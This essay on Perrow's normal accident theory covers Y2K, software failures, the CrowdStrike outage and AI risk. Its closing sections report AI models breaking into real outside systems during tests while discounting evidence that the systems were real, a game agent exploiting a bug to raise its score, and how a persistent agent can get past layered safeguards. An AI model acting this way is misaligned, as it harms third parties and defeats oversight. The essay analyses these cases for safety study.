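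Quiggin also thinks the evidence was available beforehand. Financial programs process future dates, and many organisations began their 2000 fiscal year in 1999, so failures should have been spread over many months. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of failures to occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many afterwards. Because no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That estimate was reasonable but uncertain. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 was three, there was still about a 5 percent chance of seeing none, and Gartner's proportions imply that five or six more would have followed. Equipment that reads only the current date would also have given no warning before midnight.

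One reply from defenders of the repair effort is that poorly prepared countries had fewer computers. This is plausible for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy and adds that countries with old computer systems should have suffered most.

A better reply is that Italy was better prepared than it looked. Umpleby learned at the January conference that multinational corporations had been working with local utilities and suppliers for years, apparently without telling the government. When the Italian coordinator began checking with key utilities, they replied, "It's been fixed." If this is right, the Italian government's late start is a poor measure of how much had been repaired. In Russia and Ukraine, power plants with faulty automatic systems ran under manual control. But Umpleby relies largely on what participants said at the conference, and participants in a vast repair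 effort had a motive to believe in it.

Late starters also had an easier job. The Cooperation Center reports that in 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of business software, and that automated tools later cut this to a few cents. Early starters also published what they had learned about embedded chips, so others could go straight to the vulnerable ones. Quiggin answers that this fits badly with the claim that every device needed checking, and asks why Australia did not wait as well. The Center replies that the countries most dependent on computers could not take the chance. That seems a fair defence of decisions made in 1997, but it does not show that those decisions were necessary.

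The Center's own spending figures support Quiggin's argument more than the defence. Its index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, runs from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a 159-fold difference, yet the Center saw no significant difference in outcomes. The Center presented this range as narrower than critics supposed, and attributed it partly to late starts and hidden costs.

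Both sides tend to neglect a third explanation, that there was less to repair than expected. The Senate committee reports that experts in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail, whereas tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001 percent. For 50 billion chips, that lowers the expected number of failures from at least a billion to about 500,000. One reason, according to Quiggin, is that changing a battery resets a chip's clock, so a device that depended critically on the date would already have failed whenever it lost power.

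Anderson's evidence on this point is unusually good because he published it three weeks before the rollover, before anyone could adjust it to fit the outcome. He had helped survey the systems of Cambridge University, which has about 150 departments, institutes and colleges whose work ranges from treating patients to running particle accelerators. The survey found real faults, some in expensive equipment, but none that would have been serious if ignored until January. If an electronic door system failed, for example, somebody could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. Anderson concluded that most of the effort had been wasted, at least in organisations of this kind. He still thought a large bank might collapse, because a bank cannot go back to paper.

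Some of the programmers who replied to Quiggin worked on systems that left less room for improvisation. In a comment on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a look back after 25 years, a software engineer recalls finding faults that would have affected a laboratory company serving millions of patients in Queensland. Blood samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so a stoppage there could have done harm within hours. Another programmer, commenting on the John Q post of 2006, argued that fixing systems as they broke would have failed if many had broken together, because too few people knew the old languages. Otherwise separate companies were, in effect, coupled because they relied on the same pool of programmers.

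### Repair or loose coupling?

Whether failures would have spread without the spending on repairs matters more to Perrow's theory than whether the money was well spent. If the repairs explain why so little went wrong, similar systems that nobody repaired should have failed more often. The failures that did happen should have stayed where they began if loose coupling is the explanation.

Checking the first prediction would require records of which systems people had repaired and how each one performed afterwards. Comparing countries is too crude, as the argument over Italy shows. Governments could have commissioned such a study in 2000, but Quiggin found no serious evaluation anywhere. Australia's official account of a programme that cost an estimated A$12 billion ran to 17 pages.

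The evidence on the second prediction is stronger, and it favours loose coupling. Some failures came at the rollover, but surveys quoted by Quiggin found that over 70 percent of companies had Y2K glitches before 1 January, and the public noticed almost none of them. These earlier glitches are especially informative because they happened on ordinary working days, without a holiday lull or command centres full of engineers. In February 2000, the Cooperation Center similarly described infrastructures as "both connected and resilient".

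Two things weaken this evidence. Organisations repaired power and telecommunications first, so the remaining faults were mostly in systems whose failure could do little damage elsewhere. Repair also reduces interactions faster than it reduces failures. Cutting simultaneous failures from 1,000 to 100 cuts the number of pairs that might interact from 499,500 to 4,950, or to about a hundredth. A world full of dangerous connections could therefore look loosely coupled because few things had failed at once.

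Some evidence suggests that the connections were real. The National Research Council found that the links between units were the hardest part of the US Air Force's repair work, and that attempts to divide the problem into separate pieces had largely failed. Most likely, the rollover was calm because dangerous faults were rarer than people had feared, engineers had repaired many of the worst, and the rest mostly did not spread to other systems. It is probably no longer possible to determine how much each factor contributed.

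### Perrow's revision

Perrow came to a similar view in about 2001. In *Accidents, Normal* he wrote that widespread remediation had "apparently saved us from having a world-wide normal accident". He also conceded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". Cash machines, credit card systems, traffic lights and many power plants had failed, but the failures were isolated. He added that failures were less likely to interact when everyone was watching for them, as people had been. He called the outcome very reassuring.

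He then narrowed the theory to single systems, such as a nuclear plant, an aircraft or a chemical plant, which are hard-wired and therefore tightly coupled. These systems may be only loosely coupled to one another. A reactor can have a normal accident, but this does not mean that a society full of reactors, banks and telephone exchanges can have one in the same way.

To describe the looser connections, Perrow contrasted a grid with a web. A grid is the engineer's picture, in which designers have fixed the connections and a failed link blocks whatever depended on it. A web is the sociologist's picture. Its relationships overlap, run in parallel, dissolve and form again, so that people can usually find another way to reach their goal, including ways that no engineer planned. He thought researchers had neglected this kind of resilience, in which operators and even customers discover the alternative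 paths. Cambridge's metal locks and Russia's manually run power plants are good examples. (The electric grid itself behaved rather like a web that night.)

This is in tension with Perrow's earlier criticism of redundancy, since a web contains a lot of it. The two views are compatible if the value of redundancy depends on where the alternatives come from. An engineered backup is vulnerable to common-mode failure, whereas a clerk with a chequebook does not depend on the accounting software. The entry cites the 1999 edition for the idea that a sociological view can challenge pessimists about large systems, so Perrow may already have doubted such pessimism before the rollover.

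The narrower theory fits the events of January 2000, but its boundary between single systems and webs is vague. Perrow's examples of single systems include part of the world's financial transactions and the feeding practices of livestock farms, neither of which is obviously hard-wired. Unless researchers can say beforehand where one system ends and the next begins, they can call any set of systems a single system if it fails together and a web if it doesn't.

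Perrow did not think the web view changed his policy advice much. He still expected more accidents in chemical and nuclear plants, and he listed "computer crashes in an increasingly interactive world" among the new threats.

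## From Y2K to software and AI

Perrow returned to computer crashes in a 2008 draft paper on software, and published a shorter version in 2011. He had to explain why software, which fails all the time, had not yet caused a catastrophe.

### Software failures before 2011

Perrow (2008), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, relied on a study by three Canadian researchers, Rahman, Beznosov and Marti. They used an online message board where volunteers report software trouble to collect 347 well-documented failures in critical infrastructure worldwide from 1994 to 2005. The failures were spread fairly evenly over sectors such as power, transport, health care and banking. Three-quarters came from software, including weaknesses that let hackers in, and the rest came from hardware faults, overload or natural forces. Most of the failures were unintentional.

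These failures had disrupted airports and hospitals and shut down parts of government, but none had set off explosive or toxic substances. There were few deaths, and most seemed to be in aircraft accidents. Perrow concluded that the problem was limited, at an average of 29 failures a year. That average covers all 347 failures, and the software failures alone averaged about 22 a year. The yearly total had risen to about 62 by 2005, perhaps only because infrastructure contained more software. Perrow also cited an estimate that 80 percent of failures go unreported. If that is right, the true total was around 1,700, though the unreported failures were presumably milder.

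In Perrow's examples, faulty code rarely caused the damage alone. A Mars orbiter had worked for more than nine years when engineers sent it new software containing an error, which stopped its solar panels from turning towards the sun. The craft went into a safe mode meant for such emergencies, but in that mode its radiators happened to point at the sun, and the battery overheated and failed. This looks like a normal accident in which a safety device played a part.

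Other cases were plainly preventable. In 2004 an air traffic control centre in California failed because a countdown timer in its software reached zero, and the backup failed within a minute. Experts knew about the bug, and the aviation authority had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days, but nobody restarted it that month.

### Modularity

In the published version of *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2011) argued that large companies' preference for integrated over modular design was a greater threat than errors in the code. A modular system is built from parts joined only through defined interfaces, so a failure tends to stay inside one part.

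Dividing a system into modules reduces the number of possible interactions. If any of 100 components can affect any other, there are 4,950 possible interacting pairs. If designers divide the components into ten modules of ten, there are 45 pairs inside each module and 45 pairs of modules, for a total of 495. Engineers can also test each module separately and then test the interfaces, whereas they can test an integrated system only as a whole.

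Integrated design is often cheaper and faster. Perrow thought Microsoft also wanted to keep competitors' programs out by building applications into the kernel, the core of the operating system. This made it easier for an intruder who got into an application to reach the kernel. Perrow considered the custom software that runs power stations and chemical plants fairly reliable, but companies were connecting it to office computers that ran Windows. One expert roughly estimated that only about 100 people in the United States understood both kinds of system.

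Perrow's evidence came mainly from Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who measured how far a change to one component of a program forces changes in others. Changes spread less in open-source programs, written by scattered volunteers, than in comparable programs written by a single team. But when a single team redesigned the Mozilla browser to simplify it, the browser became more modular than a Linux system, so companies can choose to make their software modular.

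This evidence supports Perrow's argument only indirectly. MacCormack and colleagues studied how design changes spread, and Perrow inferred that failures and attacks spread in the same way. MacCormack's team could not examine Microsoft's kernel, and Perrow admitted he could not prove Microsoft's software was to blame. In his draft, he also reports a March 2008 hacking contest in which hackers broke into a Mac in two minutes while Windows Vista survived for a day, although he considered Apple's design more modular.

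Perrow also argued that Microsoft's dominance had not led to far more damage because computers around the world run different security programs behind different firewalls on different networks, which gives the internet "an inescapable modularity". This fits his view after Y2K that society is more like a web than a grid. Yet a page later he concluded that virtually all critical infrastructure in the United States was ripe for a normal accident. The two claims are compatible if he meant accidents confined to single plants, but his wording suggests he meant wider ones.

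### The forecast of 1,000 deaths

In the 2008 draft, Perrow wrote that a software failure killing 1,000 or more people might be only "5 or 10 years" away, which put the latest date at 2018. He kept the interval in 2011, which moved the latest date to 2021, and added that the failure might be deliberate.

The best-known software disaster of the period falls well short. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A new automatic system called MCAS had pushed each aircraft's nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The software did what its designers had specified, so the crashes count as software failures only if the term includes errors in the specification. Perrow included these errors and thought they were much more common than operator errors.

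The crashes were not normal accidents by Perrow's test, because designers can foresee that a sensor will fail. Kroll, Smart and colleagues attribute them to business pressure in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). Boeing argued to regulators that the system's record on a military tanker was enough to show it was safe, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

A spreadsheet error may have come closer to fulfilling the 2011 forecast. In autumn 2020, a file used by English health authorities reached its maximum number of rows, and nearly 16,000 positive COVID-19 tests reached contact tracers late. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared areas with many and few delayed cases and estimated that the error led to more than 1,500 deaths. If that estimate is right, the forecast came true, though Perrow had been thinking of software in systems "loaded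 with deadly substance". The row limit was a known property of the file format, which makes this a component failure accident.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update, and Windows computers around the world crashed, restarted and crashed again. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. But many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. In *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, Raghavan and Schneier (2024) report that airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights and that emergency telephone systems, factories and courthouses went down.

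CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing value. The company's program on each computer compares activity there with patterns of known attacks, which CrowdStrike updates through small files. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first few files had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed a 21st value. The file of 19 July required a specific match in that field. CrowdStrike's validation software passed the file because it was written as if the program supplied 21 values. The program then read past the end of its list, and since part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the whole computer crashed.

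CrowdStrike blamed the outage on a "confluence" of problems, which sounds like a normal accident. The EIS Council called such events normal accidents in its comments on the outage, but it seems to have meant that they keep happening, which is not what Perrow meant by "normal".

In an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, the engineer Laura Nolan asked whether the outage was a normal accident or an ordinary organisational one, and left the question open. Much of her evidence suggests it was organisational. Experienced engineers have often seen a bad configuration file crash the program that reads it, and the internet company Akamai had found a remedy 20 years earlier. Nolan was reluctant to blame CrowdStrike's engineers, because software engineering has no agreed body of knowledge that would have taught them this. The lack of one affects how much they were to blame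 more than whether anyone could have foreseen the failure. Reading beyond the end of a list is a very familiar error, and CrowdStrike developed a check for the mismatch on the day of the outage. By Perrow's test, then, this was a component failure accident.

The outage was also a common-mode failure. Each of the 8.5 million computers failed because it had received the same file, not because another computer had failed. *Cyber-Hurricanes and Automotive Software* (2024), a blog post on vehicle safety, compares such events to a hurricane, which damages every house in a town at once. It puts the outage in the same class as date faults such as the Unix problem of 2038, when systems that count the seconds since 1970 in a 32-bit number will run out of digits. Y2K was also a date fault and belongs in that class.

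Perrow's theory does help explain why the damage was so great. CrowdStrike had made the coupling tight by sending such files to all customers at once and giving them no way to delay delivery. It did this because customers who wait are exposed to new attacks. Nolan points out that faults this severe usually show up within minutes, so even a short trial on a few machines would have helped. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged delivery and given customers more control over it.

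The outage also exposed a weakness in Perrow's argument about modularity. He had listed the variety of security programs among the internet's protections, but the failed computers all ran the same one. Nolan suggests that regulation contributed, because buying such a product is an easy way to meet security requirements, and this concentrates customers on a few suppliers. Still, more than 99 percent of Windows machines kept working, and some organisations worked around the failure. Ryanair, for example, boarded passengers using paper lists.

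### How writers on AI use the theory

Early applications of the theory to AI differ mainly in whether they treat accidents as avoidable. In a 2018 paper on regulating for "normal AI accidents", the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that AI was prone to them because it is opaque, acts quickly and spreads under competitive pressure. Opacity corresponds to complexity in the theory, speed to coupling, and competitive pressure to production pressure.

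Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, answered Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable with high reliability theory. He proposed that people and AI systems should form a high reliability organisation. The AI would watch for anomalies and for complacency or overconfidence in the people it works with, and could halt operations. From Perrow's point of view, this is another safety device that can fail or act at the wrong moment.

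Dietterich's other main recommendation, not to deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot be reliable, is closer to Perrow. His example is face recognition. At 15 public events, police in South Wales correctly identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms. Officers with time to check each alarm might cope with this many errors, but an officer with a body camera facing an apparently armed suspect could not. In Perrow's terms, the second situation is too tightly coupled for such an error-prone signal.

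Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned both theories into a rating scheme. An analyst lists everything an AI system's output can affect and rates the coupling and complexity of each connection. The analyst also estimates how much time people would have to intervene, how much of the system's internal state they can see, and how easily they could correct a fault. Williams and Yampolskiy applied the scheme to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting hate speech in 2016. They rated its coupling and complexity as high and found that people would have had only seconds to intervene. They recommended having a person check every post, which would have allowed more time.

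The scheme is useful because it rates an AI system's connections as well as the system itself, and the same model might be harmless in a laboratory but dangerous in a chemical plant. However, the ratings depend on judgment, as Perrow's chart did. Williams and Yampolskiy also write that any system will produce normal accidents at a large enough scale, whereas Perrow claimed this only for systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. They are closer to Perrow when they warn that tools for explaining an AI's decisions add complexity and can mislead operators when they fail, as conflicting pressure gauges did at Three Mile Island.

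More recent work gives more weight to management. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew of the dangers before disasters such as Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl but did not act, and they call it a misconception that these disasters arose from unforeseeable interactions. Perrow reached essentially the same conclusion in his afterword, though they cite only the 1984 edition. They also apply this conclusion to Three Mile Island, which Perrow did not. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) similarly adds Vaughan's idea to Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, arguing that years of informal workarounds led up to the accident.

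Kroll and colleagues nevertheless keep Perrow's point that safe parts do not guarantee a safe system. They object to treating a model's good score on a safety benchmark as evidence that a hospital or bank can use it safely. They add that a large general-purpose model may look like a single component but contains many components and inputs. By Perrow's reasoning about software, such a model is an extreme case of integrated design, because engineers cannot test its pieces separately.

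Common-mode failure may be the most useful of Perrow's concepts here, because companies can run many copies of the same AI system. *Cyber-Hurricanes and Automotive Software* gives the example of a power cut that darkens a city's traffic lights and may leave every car in a self-driving fleet unable to handle the junctions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a simpler lesson from the 737 MAX. It compares an AI agent that acts on one unchecked piece of retrieved information to an aircraft that relies on one sensor, and recommends that no system take a consequential action on a single unverified input.

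### Was the postscript a bridge to AI?

The postscript seems to have played almost no part in this. Where these writers discuss Perrow, they use his general theory, never his argument about Y2K. Perrow had the best reason to connect the two subjects, but his 2011 article cites the 1999 edition only for complexity, coupling and normal accidents, and does not mention Y2K.

The afterword had slightly more influence. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, cite the 1999 edition for its judgment that Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl involved serious management failures and were not inevitable. They cite it while discussing how institutions might govern powerful AI together. They warn that such cooperation can make institutions dependent on one another, so that one failure leads to another, and can entangle their work in unexpected ways. These dangers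 closely resemble Perrow's tight coupling and interactive complexity.

Citations of the 1999 edition are a poor guide to the influence of its new parts. Williams and Yampolskiy cite pages 62 to 100, which belong to the original book. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the updated edition among sources on Challenger, Chernobyl and safety culture, which the afterword covers, but so does much other literature. Conversely, a citation dated 1984 may refer to the later edition. Dietterich and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) both date the book to 1984 but name Princeton as the publisher, although Basic Books published it that year. They may have used the later edition or copied a mistaken reference.

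### Two cases from 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its AI models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

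These incidents have one feature of a normal accident. The statement about the simulation would have been harmless in a closed environment, but once the connection was open, it gave the models a reason to misread what they saw, much as the valve light misled the operators at Three Mile Island. By Perrow's criterion, though, the incidents were component failure accidents. People isolate such tests because they foresee what a connection could lead to, and checking the network would have prevented the break-ins.

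The second case is a series of outages in November 2026 at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked. Without a link there was no cascade, so the series as a whole was not a normal accident.

The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to urgent patching, as organisations hurried to repair software flaws that AI had found. This fits Perrow's warning that safety measures can cause failures. It also involves the choice CrowdStrike faced, because testing a patch for longer leaves the flaw open for longer. The official explanation does not settle how the patch caused the outage, so it is unclear whether this was a normal accident. Hurried patching could also make separate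 organisations fail in the same week without any of them affecting another.

### Systems that pursue goals

The Anthropic incidents raise a more basic objection to applying Perrow's theory to AI. In the accidents he describes, such as those at nuclear plants, failures combine by chance. But an AI agent may look for ways past anything that blocks its goal, including safeguards. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time. By chance, all three will fail together one time in a million. An agent that can keep trying each safeguard, and remember which ones failed, will get past all three far more often.

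Perrow drew a similar distinction in 2011, writing that accidental incidents in control systems "will be random, while a strategic adversary may direct targeted attacks". He was thinking of human attackers, but his reasoning also applies to any system that searches for weaknesses, even if harm is not its goal.

Williams and Yampolskiy deal with the problem by adding separate ratings for an AI system's autonomy, the complexity of its goals and its potential to escape control. They also describe a program that was supposed to play a video game well but instead exploited a bug to raise its score directly. No part of the program had failed, since it maximised the score as instructed. Leveson and colleagues' definition of accidents, which does not require a failure, fits this case better than Perrow's.

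Williams and Yampolskiy illustrate a weakness of the added ratings with HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL scores 2 for escape potential based on its behaviour in the film, but 0 based on what its engineers believed beforehand. Developers most need such a rating when they misunderstand their system, but that is also when it is least reliable.

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" as such and argue that risk arises from how components interact in particular systems of people, organisations and machines. They are right that an agent can do harm only through the access it has, and in the Anthropic incidents that access came from a human mistake. They also object to drawing attention to hypothetical future inventions, but the models in those incidents already existed. Perrow's theory can help explain how a test environment ends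 up open to the internet. Explaining why a model then broke into other people's systems also requires knowing what it was trying to do and how it had learned to do it.
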